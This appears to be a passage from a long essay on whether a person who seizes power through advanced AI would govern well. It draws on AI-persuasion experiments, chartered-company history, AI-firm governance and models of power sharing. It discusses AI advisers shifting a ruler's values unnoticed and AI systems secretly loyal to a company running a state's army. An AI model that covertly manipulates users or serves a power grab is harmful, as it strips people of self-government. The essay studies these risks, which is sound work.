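Herd expects most people who reflect for long enough to arrive at something like *libertarian utilitarianism*. They would want others to be free and happy, but would keep a large share of resources for themselves and their own projects. He thinks this view follows from drives most people share, but doesn't claim that it is objectively correct. The reader who raised the problem of comfort finds this prediction far too specific, because many people don't mind being inconsistent and care more about other things. Similarly, a Christian might find it hard to imagine that anyone could live for centuries without turning to God.

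Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a more demanding hope, that most people with power would come to understand what makes a future good and care enough to bring it about. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so a society with slightly wrong aims could lose nearly all of it. Powerful people would have to want whatever is best, even if it turned out to be something they had never valued. Someone who would keep fighting poverty even after learning that another cause mattered more doesn't have this motive.

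With a sole ruler, only one person would have to work out what is right and do it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of doing so.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think widespread convergence is unlikely whether or not *moral realism* is true. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Their argument runs as follows:

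1. If moral realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as strange or even alien.
2. People could then learn what is right and not care about it. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, they might prefer not to find out, much as some people avoid hearing how much they ought to give to charity.
3. If moral realism is false, nothing pulls people with different starting points toward the same answer. They have to decide for themselves how far to trust their intuitions, which arguments to accept, and how far to move from their original views.
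4. Small disagreements would matter a great deal. Two people who both want as much happiness as possible might still disagree about which experiences are best, and so about what to fill the universe with.

People already agree about a lot, such as the value of health and wealth, but they can do so without sharing any deeper values, because health and wealth help with almost any goal. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions. After ten metres they are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart.

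The first step in the argument is a guess about what moral truth is like. If moral truth were close to ordinary decency, a ruler would find it much easier to accept. The third step also means something different for a sole ruler, who doesn't need to agree with anyone. He could reach values he fully endorsed, and everyone else would have to live with them.

Herd could accept most of the argument, because he has a lower standard for a good outcome. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be. A world that fell that far short could still be good by Herd's standard. His optimism therefore requires only that a ruler avoid terrible values, not that the ruler find the right ones.

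Even people who would converge under good conditions might never get the chance. Moorhouse and MacAskill list several things that could prevent it:

- Humanity could go extinct.
- Competition could determine the future without anyone choosing it.
- Some false ideas might be so compelling that people who considered them adopted them and could never give them up.
- Those in power might make the most important decisions before they had reflected.

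If power were shared, a minority with the right values could bargain with the majority for part of what it wanted, but people without power would have nothing to offer a sole ruler.

### How an AI adviser could steer the outcome

An AI adviser's approach to morality could influence what a ruler concludes when he reflects on his values. If he contradicted something he had said the day before, one AI might offer to help him make his views consistent, while another might tell him, perhaps truthfully, that he would feel more fulfilled if he studied Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology. The reader who gave these examples thinks today's models favor the first approach because of who made them.

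Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested how much this matters. They gave one version of GPT-4o *deontological* principles, for judging actions by moral rules, and another *utilitarian* principles, for judging actions by their effects on everyone's wellbeing. In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again.

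Each group moved toward its chatbot's principles. Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group on attachment to rules and 0.98 lower on concern for consequences. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues infer that people had made the principles their own. But the dilemmas were the same each time, so some people may have remembered what they had decided. The second experiment is some evidence against this, because the shift also affected people's views on contentious policies.

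Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. In one example, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. When someone rated an act above five, a chatbot argued for a more lenient view, and when they rated it below five, it argued for a stricter one:

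| What the chatbot argued for | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| More strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed. People found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them. This is indirect evidence, because someone can notice an argument and still like whoever makes it. Very high and very low ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate the same thing again, which would produce the same pattern. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but the sample was small.

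Political views can change too. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how well 19 models could change the political views of nearly 77,000 people in Britain. About 40% of the effect remained a month later. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. An AI adviser might therefore change a ruler's mind where human critics had failed, though the people in these experiments had much less to lose than a ruler would.

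But a change of mind after talking to an AI is not in itself a sign of moral progress. Lyu's two chatbots argued from rival theories and both persuaded people, and Teng's chatbot chose its side based on a number on a scale, not the merits of the case.

Persuasion sometimes clearly improves people's beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 people talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Researchers could check the AI's claims against the facts, but it is harder to check whether a ruler's new values are better than his old ones, especially if he chose the adviser that persuaded him to adopt them.

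### Whether a ruler would act on what he concluded

A ruler could accept his adviser's moral arguments and carry on as before. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who suspects that, after many years of reflection, they would see no reason to favor their partner over a stranger. This person would probably still buy their partner a birthday present. Explaining the arguments might also fail if they relied on ideas the listener couldn't follow, just as it would be hard to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

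American slaveholders had much simpler arguments to follow. Thomas Jefferson called slavery a "moral depravity", yet he owned more than 600 people during his life and freed only a handful. Some owners did free people after Virginia made it easier in 1782, and the number of free Black people there rose from about 2,000 to about 30,000 by 1810, partly through births. But the legislature made freeing people harder again in 1806, and in 1810 more than 390,000 people in the state were still enslaved.

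Arguments worked better when combined with pressure from equals. The Quakers of Philadelphia debated slavery for decades, and in 1776 they decided to expel members who refused to free the people they owned.

Elsewhere, abolition came largely through pressure from others. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, revolted in 1791 and won their freedom by force. In Britain, more than a million people signed petitions against slavery in 1833, just after a major revolt in Jamaica. Parliament then voted to end slavery in most of the empire and pay the owners £20 million in compensation. Britain also used treaties, payments and its navy to make other countries stop trading in slaves. In the United States, slavery ended only after a civil war.

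Pressure can eventually change what people believe as well as what they do. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A ruler with secure power wouldn't face this kind of pressure.

Herd could reply that slaveholders had a lot of money to lose, while an AI-empowered ruler could free everyone and lose almost nothing. Abolition is therefore weak evidence about whether such a ruler would act on his conscience. It is better evidence about what makes people examine their conscience, because enslaved people and their allies had to force the subject on those who profited from slavery. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some victims, such as chickens, can't do this, and that people could design conscious AI systems never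 to complain about their treatment.

### Ashoka's remorse after Kalinga

Ashoka, who ruled most of the Indian subcontinent in the third century BCE, is perhaps the best-known example of a powerful ruler who changed his mind. In an inscription called Major Rock Edict XIII, he states that 150,000 people were deported and 100,000 died in his conquest of Kalinga, on the east coast, and that many more died afterwards. He writes that he feels remorse and now prefers to win people over through *dhamma*, or right conduct.

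Nobody seems to have forced him to write this. He had won the war and had no rival of similar strength nearby, so he was more secure than most rulers in history. Other inscriptions describe medical care for people and animals, wells along the roads and limits on the killing of animals. There is no record of him fighting another major war of conquest.

But nearly all the evidence for Ashoka's remorse comes from texts he wrote for the public. The edict that expresses it also warns the forest peoples that he still has the power to punish them, and he left that edict out of the inscriptions he put up in Kalinga. He did not give up Kalinga or abolish the death penalty, though he gave condemned prisoners three days' grace.

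Buddhist legends written down centuries later portray Ashoka as a monster before his conversion, but they credit monks, not the Kalinga war, with converting him. Their writers had reason to exaggerate the change. In one legend, he orders the killing of thousands of followers of a rival sect even after becoming a Buddhist.

His motives are uncertain too. The historian Romila Thapar argues that teaching dhamma helped Ashoka hold together a large and varied empire. A ruler who needed nobody's cooperation would lack that motive. Ashoka does show that a victorious ruler can publicly condemn what he has done, which gives Herd some support. But he had already gained everything he wanted from the war he regretted, and he kept all of it.

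### How early choices could last

Ashoka urged his descendants not to seek new conquests, but he couldn't make them obey. A general killed the last ruler of his dynasty about fifty years after his death. MacAskill argues that AI could give a ruler several ways to make his values last:

- *Enforcement.* The ruler could have an AI system enforce a constitution and keep copies of the original system in several places. If a later version seemed to drift from its purpose, he could have the original check it.
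- *Long life.* Had Stalin been able to copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the government, the police and the army with copies of himself.
- *Designed subjects.* A ruler who could choose the preferences of new people and AI systems could make them approve of him. He would then have no need for surveillance, and he would hear no criticism that might change his mind.
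- *Self-modification.* A religious ruler might make himself incapable of doubt. He could give himself a wish to obey his favorite teacher, together with a wish never to lose that wish.

Lock-in can occur even when change is possible. MacAskill points out that a ruler who could change his mind but never does may have the same effect on the future as one who can't.

Herd doubts that a secure ruler would bind himself, but a ruler might see doing so as a way to protect what he values most. MacAskill suggests that leaving one's values open can look reckless, because liberals and fascists may each fear that the other side will one day take over. The experiments on persuasion suggest another reason, since a ruler who knew that an AI could change his convictions without his noticing might want to make them unchangeable first.

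A ruler could also lock in his power gradually, through a series of smaller decisions. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure it for another twenty, and then uses the twenty to secure it for forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Each extension could look like a sensible precaution to a ruler who still intended to reconsider everything later.

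This weakens Herd's argument from time. If a ruler had a 2% chance each year of starting to reflect with an open mind, he would have an 87% chance of doing so within a century. But if he also had a 6% chance each year of making his values permanent, the chance that he would reflect first would be 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%, even if he lived forever. Those odds would improve only if he became more willing to reflect or if it became harder for him to make his values permanent.

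## Companies that have ruled territories

The head of an AI project who seized power might rule through a company and its board. Companies have governed millions of people, with their own soldiers, judges and tax collectors. They also already outlive the people who run them, whereas a ruler who wants his values to outlive him may need new technology.

### How traders came to govern

A *chartered company* was a business given special rights by a monarch or parliament, usually including a monopoly on trade with some part of the world. Investors bought shares in it and received dividends. Its traders worked months' journey from home among armed rivals, so the charter often also let the company build forts, hire soldiers and make treaties.

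Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600. The company later minted coins, collected taxes and ran courts, as ProMarket describes. In 1788 the politician Edmund Burke called it "a state in the disguise of a merchant".

Many historians thought the East India Company's merchants had become rulers almost by accident, after military victories in the 1750s and 1760s. Stern (2011) argues in *The Company-State* that the company was a kind of government long before that. In its early settlements it taxed residents, looked after public health and waged war, and its leaders debated what rulers and subjects owed each other. If Stern is right, a company can acquire the habits of a government well before most people think of it as one.

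At first the company treated its power to rule as a privilege from the Crown and Parliament. As it expanded through war, it came to claim that power as its own right, and the English state, which had tolerated ambiguity about the source of that power, began to push back. This account comes from Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, which draws on the records of 16,740 meetings of managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795.

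### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company's army defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and a larger alliance in 1764. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighboring provinces, in return for a fixed annual payment. Robert Clive, who governed Bengal for the company, told the directors to expect a surplus of about £1.65 million a year.

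The East India Company's shareholders wanted a share of Bengal's taxes. In 1766 and 1767 they voted to raise the dividend from 6% to 10% and then to 12.5%, against the directors' advice. Parliament blocked the second increase but made the company pay the government £400,000 a year, so the state also had a financial interest in those taxes.

The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and famine lasted through 1770. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, thought at least a third of the people had died, or about ten million if Bengal had 30 million inhabitants. The historian Rajat Datta argues for a figure nearer 1.2 million. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, and History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* describes the famine as massive but poorly documented.

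The tax records are much better. Hastings reported these collections to the directors:

| Year | Taxes collected (million rupees) |
|---|---|
| 1768–69 | 15.3 |
| 1769–70 | 13.1 |
| 1770–71 | 14.0 |
| 1771–72 | 15.7 |

So the company collected more after the famine than before it, from far fewer people if Hastings was right about the deaths. He wrote that the revenue had been "violently kept up to its former standard". One method was to make survivors pay the taxes of neighbors who had died or fled. The colonial official W. W. Hunter later calculated that the company had canceled less than 5% of the land tax in the worst year and raised it by 10% for the next year.

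Drought caused the harvest to fail, but Morrisette's *No Occasion for Coffins* also blames greed and mismanagement. The company's letters to Bengal from 1771 to 1773, listed in Famine Tales' *Sources at the British Library*, discuss how a grain monopoly had made the famine worse. They also contain charges of oppression against Muhammad Reza Khan, the Indian minister who had run much of the tax administration, and the charges he made in return. An inquiry later cleared him.

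In 1771 the company raised its dividend back to 12.5%. A year later it couldn't pay its debts. Its army had used up much of the surplus from Bengal, its warehouses were full of unsold tea, and a banking crisis made it hard to borrow. The government lent it £1.4 million in 1773, and Parliament took some control in exchange. The Regulating Act of that year named a governor-general and council for Bengal, banned officials from accepting presents, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India. In 1784 another act put a government board above the directors, with the final say on war, diplomacy and taxes.

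This control came three years after the worst of the famine. The deaths had caused some outrage after London newspapers printed a horrifying letter from a company employee in 1771. But Parliament had its best opportunity to impose terms when the company needed money.

### The Banda Islands and Hudson Bay

The Dutch East India Company (VOC) did far worse to the people of the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia. According to Het Scheepvaartmuseum, the Dutch maritime museum, nutmeg and mace grew nowhere else until the middle of the 18th century. The VOC pressed the islands' leaders into contracts to sell only to it, at low prices, but islanders kept trading with others.

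According to Histori Bersama, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the VOC's governor-general, concluded that the company could control the trade only by evicting or killing the inhabitants, and its directors approved his 1621 expedition. About 1,000 of some 15,000 people remained on the islands. The others died, fled or became slaves elsewhere.

The VOC still needed workers to grow the nutmeg, so it divided the land into plantations and brought in enslaved people. It also returned several hundred of the islanders it had deported, because the new planters didn't know how to tend the trees. The company's need for labor had not protected the islanders as a people, because it thought it could replace them. As in settler colonies, the inhabitants were an obstacle to outsiders who wanted something valuable, though the VOC wanted a monopoly more than the land itself.

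The Hudson's Bay Company could not replace the people it traded with. Its English charter of 1670 gave it a monopoly on trade and, on paper, ownership of all the land draining into Hudson Bay, in what is now Canada, but its few employees lived in trading posts on the coast. Carlos and Lewis (2002) explain in *Marketing in the Land of Hudson Bay* that Indigenous people hunted and trapped the animals and brought the furs to the posts. If the company treated them badly, they could stay away or sell to the French.

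eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* cites research that found the fur trade at first raised Indigenous people's standard of living. But the company paid them in credit they could spend only at the post where they sold their furs, so they couldn't look for better prices elsewhere. It didn't pay them in cash until the late 19th century, when the railroad was bringing rival traders closer.

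The Hudson's Bay Company grew harsher after it merged with its main rival in 1821. George Simpson, who ran much of its territory, wrote the next year that the best way to control Indigenous people was "letting them feel their dependence upon us". Many of them now relied on the company for guns and ammunition. In 1869, without consulting the inhabitants, the company agreed to sell its territory to Canada, which wanted farmland more than furs.

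The East India Company needed Bengal's farmers as much as the Hudson's Bay Company needed trappers. But unlike trappers, who could take their furs to another buyer, the farmers couldn't move their fields, and soldiers could make them pay.

### What was corporate about their conduct

Most of the East India Company's shareholders never met a Bengali farmer, and they could sell their shares if they expected trouble. Letters took about six months to travel between London and Calcutta, so the directors often learned of a disaster too late to help. The directors did learn how much money was coming in, and shareholders judged them by it.

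The company's employees in India were close enough to see the suffering, but many had come to get rich. Junior clerks earned as little as £5 a year and made their money by trading for themselves. A parliamentary committee counted more than £2 million in presents that company men received in Bengal between 1757 and 1765. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that every official wanted to leave India with his fortune as soon as he could, and wouldn't care if an earthquake swallowed the country after he left.

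Suppose canceling a village's tax costs 100 rupees this year but saves enough farmers to bring in an extra 30 rupees in each of the next ten years. A ruler who stays for those ten years gains 200 rupees. An official who goes home after two years has cost the company 40 rupees by the time he leaves, and his successor gets the credit for the later revenue.

The famine hurt the company in the long run. In 1789 the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, wrote that a third of its territory was jungle. Even a ruler who cared only about money would have had reason to keep more farmers alive, so greed alone doesn't explain the tax collection. It also mattered that the people making the decisions expected to be elsewhere when the losses came.

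But governments without shareholders have also presided over famines. More than two million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943–44, by History Ireland's estimate, when the British Crown had ruled India for over eighty years. The company's structure may have made its rule worse, but Bengalis had little power over their rulers under either the company or the Crown.

An AI company could avoid some of these problems, because loyal AI officials would not be trying to make a fortune and retire to England. But if the directors wanted only revenue, they would also get it more efficiently, because no official would be corrupt or softhearted enough to leave some of it uncollected.

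### Who can remove the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic

The leaders of today's AI companies still answer to other people, at least formally. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The Foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. But only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not sit on the commercial company's board, according to the critics' campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, so to remove that whole board, most of the Foundation's directors would have to remove themselves from it.

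OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, he was back within five days, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom owned valuable shares. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman chose the current board. The law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that its members are no more constrained than the 2023 directors were and probably won't do anything dramatic soon, but that their successors might.

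Anthropic divides control between two small groups. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and any four of them can decide how to cast it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. It can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but it could appoint directors who would.

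The founders might be able to prevent that. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the company's filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. One law professor told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is a gamble on the trustees' character. The public has been able to buy Anthropic's shares since 19 November 2026, but those shareholders can't outvote either group.

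Altman's return shows how much formal powers can depend on people's cooperation. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and the company would have been worth little without them. If AI could do their work, the same threat would matter little. The outcome might then depend on whose instructions the AI systems followed, and a chief executive who controlled the systems could ignore the board and the staff.

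### Which of the old checks would remain

AI companies depend on creditors, as the old companies did. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic also depends heavily on its five largest customers, which supply about a quarter of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

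These investors, suppliers and customers could now seriously damage the company by withdrawing. They would lose this leverage if the company could build its own chips and power stations. It would still owe money under its old contracts, but these protect creditors only if a court can enforce them.

Hired soldiers were another check on company rule, though a slow one. In 1857 much of the East India Company's Bengal army mutinied, and the rebellion led the British government to take over the company's territories the next year. The rebellion was more than a protest against bad government, and the British killed huge numbers of people in suppressing it. A company that used reliably loyal machines instead of soldiers would not face such a mutiny.

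A company's charter mattered because the state could enforce it. Parliament could control the East India Company partly because its directors, shareholders and warehouses were in England, while its army was months away by sea and had never policed London. The Dutch state likewise took over the bankrupt Dutch East India Company (VOC) in the 1790s.

AI companies also have offices and data centers within reach of governments, and officials can still impose conditions on them. OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, for example, required an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But if AI secretly loyal to a company ran the government's army and ministries, officials could revoke the company's charter and have no one to enforce the decision. This check therefore lasts only as long as the state has people or machines that the company doesn't control.

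A state takeover might not help the public, because it would transfer the company's systems to whoever controlled the state, and that person might treat people no better than the directors had.

### A company that no longer needed customers

The Hudson's Bay Company profited by keeping trappers willing to trade, while the VOC profited by getting rid of the Bandanese. A company normally makes its profit by selling things to people who can pay. If its machines could make everything its leaders wanted, the leaders would gain little from sales, so they would lose both the reason to please customers and the reason to rob people for money. They might still seek revenue out of habit, or because they were competing with other companies for land and minerals.

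An act of 1833 ended the East India Company's ordinary trade and gave its shareholders a fixed dividend of 10.5%, paid from Indian taxes. The company still sold opium and salt under government monopolies, but its shareholders no longer gained when it earned more. With profit less important, other motives had more influence, and not all of them were kinder. Directors still valued the right to give jobs in India to friends and relatives, some officials promoted English education or other reforms they believed in, and governors-general went on annexing Indian states. But the company still needed soldiers and taxpayers, and it answered to Parliament, so its record can't show what its directors would have done with complete freedom.

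At today's AI companies, control is already less closely tied to profit. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which must consider other people's interests as well as shareholders', though Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* points out that the board decides how much weight to give each. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, and its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

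This makes it less likely that such a company would extract money from people to pay a dividend, as the East India Company did. It also gives a few leaders more freedom to decide what benefits humanity. While the company needs money, customers and investors can withhold it if the leaders get this wrong. If it no longer needed money, people outside the company would have to rely on the leaders' values, or on whatever power the leaders had left to others.

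## Rule by a group compared with rule by one person

A company's board divides power among several people who can restrain one another. So does a junta, a committee of military officers that governs a country. If a group like this controlled advanced AI, people outside it might be unable to stop it, but its members might still stop each other.

### What several rulers can do that one can't

Members of a ruling group can block a colleague's worst ideas, they know things that he doesn't, and they can remove him if he becomes dangerous. Suppose each possible ruler has a 5% chance of being willing to order a massacre. If five of them are picked at random to rule together, the chance that a majority is willing is about 0.1%. But if the five chose one another because they think alike, that chance could be close to 5%.

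A veto can block good decisions as well as bad ones. If each of five rulers independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to feed people who had lost their jobs to machines, the plan would pass 99% of the time under majority rule, but only 59% of the time if each ruler had a veto.

### Why the others need a credible threat

Insiders are the greatest danger to most autocrats. Between 1946 and 2008, they removed about two-thirds of the autocrats who lost power unconstitutionally. The political scientist Milan Svolik (2012), in *And Then There Was One!*, studies how some leaders escape this danger. His model, which he first set out in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, works roughly as follows:

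1. A leader and his allies share power.
2. The leader can use his position to take more than his share, for instance by putting his own people in command of the guard.
3. His allies can threaten a coup to deter him, but coups are risky, and the allies can't see everything he does.
4. If he takes only a little at a time, each step seems too small to justify a coup.
5. Eventually he is so strong that a coup would fail, and the allies have no threat left.

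Suppose an ally's share of power is worth 100 to him, and a coup has a 50% chance of preserving that share and a 50% chance of leaving him with nothing. The leader takes 10 from him and uses it to win over some officers, which lowers the coup's chance of success to 40%. The ally still has 90, while a coup is now worth only 40 on average, so he accepts the loss. He can reason the same way about the next four losses. By then he has 50 left and a coup has no chance, so the leader can take the rest. The ally would have done better to rebel at the start, if he could have foreseen the later losses and persuaded others to join him.

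Formal rules don't solve this problem by themselves. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik 2009) argues that parties and legislatures can help dictators and their allies share power, but only if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

### The Soviet leadership under Stalin and after him

Stalin took power in this gradual way. He became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, which gave him influence over appointments. He sided with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Leon Trotsky, then with Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and finally turned on Bukharin. Each time, enough of his colleagues thought someone else was the greater danger.

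In mid-1924 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had seven full members. By the end of 1940 Stalin was the only one alive. The state had shot four of the others, one had killed himself, and a Soviet agent had murdered Trotsky in Mexico. Ordinary people had no more protection than Stalin's colleagues, and in 1937 and 1938 the state shot about 680,000 people.

When Stalin died in March 1953, his successors had good reason to fear another ruler like him. In June they arrested Lavrenty Beria, who controlled the security police, and in December they had him shot. After that, leaders who lost a power struggle were generally dismissed rather than killed. Khrushchev sent one defeated rival to Mongolia as ambassador in 1957, and when his colleagues removed Khrushchev in 1964, they gave him a pension. By 1971 Leonid Brezhnev was the leading figure, but Wesson wrote in *The USSR* that he was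 no despot and had officially taken on no new powers.

The public became safer too. The new leaders released more than a million prisoners within months of Stalin's death, and mass executions stopped. But they crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956, and their troops shot striking workers at Novocherkassk in 1962.

This is some evidence that rule by a group is safer, but Stalin may have been crueler than his successors. Svolik quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who divides Soviet history into oligarchy (rule by a few) and dictatorship, which existed only under Stalin. By that division, an oligarchy also carried out the Red Terror, in which the Bolsheviks' secret police executed at least tens of thousands of people in the years after 1918.

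Gill (2023), in *Stalin and Mao Dictators and Leaders*, argues that the group around a dictator usually has some structure and isn't always as "dog-eat-dog" as scholars tend to assume. But orderly relations among rulers mainly protect the rulers, and other people benefit only if someone in the group wants to protect them.

### A junta that agreed on murder

In Argentina, rule by a group did not prevent mass killing. The armed forces seized power in March 1976 and governed through a junta of the heads of the army, navy and air force. The three services divided government posts equally, and the junta could dismiss the president. The services still kidnapped, tortured and killed thousands of people they considered subversive, including many students and trade unionists. An official commission documented nearly 9,000 disappearances, and human rights groups put the total as high as 30,000.

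The commanders quarreled over the economy and over who should be president, but none of them vetoed the killing, because they all agreed on it. They didn't need to agree on the victims, because each service ran its own secret prisons. When a court convicted five of the commanders in 1985, it held each responsible for his own service's crimes, not for those of the whole junta. Rulers who divide a country's prisons or regions among themselves give up the power to veto one another, so a single commander can decide whether a prisoner lives.

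Argentina's junta did remove a president, Roberto Viola, in December 1981, but he was a moderate who had upset its members by opening a dialogue with civilian politicians. His successor, Leopoldo Galtieri, invaded the Falkland Islands the following April, and Argentina's defeat soon ended military rule.

### Why no doge became a dictator

For five centuries, Venice's leading families prevented any one man from taking over. They began closing the city's Great Council to outsiders in 1297, and their descendants governed until Napoleon conquered the republic in 1797. The head of state, the doge, held office for life. The nobles chose him through many rounds of voting and drawing lots, which made it hard for any faction to fix the result. He wasn't allowed to open letters from foreign governments without others present. After his death, inspectors examined his conduct and could fine his heirs.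 When Doge Marin Falier plotted to seize power in 1355, his colleagues had him beheaded within days.

Those colleagues could carry out their threat because no doge had an army in the city that obeyed only him. The nobles also depended on sailors and shipbuilders, which may help explain why they stored grain for the city's people. The nobles treated outsiders much worse. Venetians traded in slaves, and the republic brutally put down revolts in its colony of Crete.

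Venice is also an unusual case, because many other Italian city republics fell under the rule of a single lord. Its survival shows that an oligarchy can last, but it isn't evidence that most do.

### Whether people are more selfish in groups

Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, reviewed experiments comparing groups with individuals. They concluded that groups more often make the choices that standard game theory predicts, and that biases, limits on reasoning and social considerations influence individuals more.

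Groups can reason better than individuals. In one well-known test, people read about Linda, who cares about social justice, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or both a bank teller and a feminist activist. The second can't be more likely, but 85% of individuals chose it in early research. Fewer people make this mistake when they answer in twos or threes, according to Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012).

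But groups can also be less generous than individuals. Luhan, Kocher and Sutter (2006), in *Group polarization in the team dictator game reconsidered*, gave 90 students €5 each and let them share it with someone who had no say. The students gave away 19% on average when deciding alone, and 11% when they then decided in teams of three with the same amount at stake per person.

In 22 of the 30 teams, someone argued for keeping more for "ourselves". People in 11 teams used fairness as a reason to give less, typically because they thought the recipients would have done the same, while people in 6 teams used it as a reason to give more. Only the most selfish member's earlier choice significantly predicted what the team gave, though all three members' choices together explained just 8% of the variation.

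Teams moderated the most generous people but did not make giving nothing less common. The most generous individual gave away the whole €5, while no team gave more than €1.50. 40% of teams gave nothing, compared with 34% of individuals.

When the students decided alone again, they gave only 13%. Being in a team may have changed them, or they may have become less generous with repetition, since everyone made the three decisions in the same order. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, which combined 87,771 decisions from experiments where groups could profit by lying, also found that members influence one another's behavior over time.

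Not all experiments find that groups are more selfish. Charness and Sutter's *Suggested further reading* describes one by Cason and Mui in which pairs gave about as much as individuals, and the more generous partner had more influence. *How Does Group-Decision Making Affect Subsequent Individual Behavior?* found no difference between groups and individuals, and found that people who had taken part in a group decision were more generous afterwards.

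How members communicate may also affect how a group behaves. In a game where one side offers a wage and the other chooses how hard to work, groups that met face to face worked harder than individuals, while groups that used electronic chat worked less hard than individuals. Enforceable rules can also help groups cooperate. In an experiment by Kamei and Tabero (2022), teams kept up cooperation better than individuals when players could penalize those who contributed too little.

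Dividing a few euros is very different from controlling a country, but these experiments give little reason to expect that a group of rulers would be kinder than its members would be individually. In a vastly richer world, people could live well whether they received 19% or 11%, so the teams that gave nothing are more worrying than the difference between those shares.

### How many rulers would be best

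Juntas usually have only a handful of members, far fewer than the 10,000 to a million power-holders that Forethought thinks would be best in *The value of moral diversity*. That estimate comes partly from a model that treats rulers as if someone had picked them at random, and divides them into three types:

- *Bodhisattvas*, named after Buddhist figures who devote themselves to others, want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. The model assumes that they are right about what is best.
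- *Rivals* want the same resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
- *Easygoers*, who are by far the most common, would be satisfied with a good life for people in our own galaxy and don't much care about the rest.

In the model, an auction distributes the resources of space. Easygoers buy what is nearby, and bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies, which hold nearly all the resources. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, all equally rich, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value, or roughly none if there are no bodhisattvas.

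Suppose a share *p* of people are bodhisattvas and an equal share are rivals. The chance that all *N* rulers are easygoers is (1 − 2*p*)ᴺ. Otherwise at least one ruler wants the distant galaxies, and because the two types are equally common, bodhisattvas get half of them on average. The expected value is therefore

½(1 − (1 − 2*p*)ᴺ).

Forethought then adds *destroyers*, people who would wreck the future if they could, for instance by setting off a physical process that destroyed the universe. A single destroyer reduces the value to zero. If a share *d* of people are destroyers, the expected value becomes

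½((1 − *d*)ᴺ − (1 − *d* − 2*p*)ᴺ).

If 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival, the results are:

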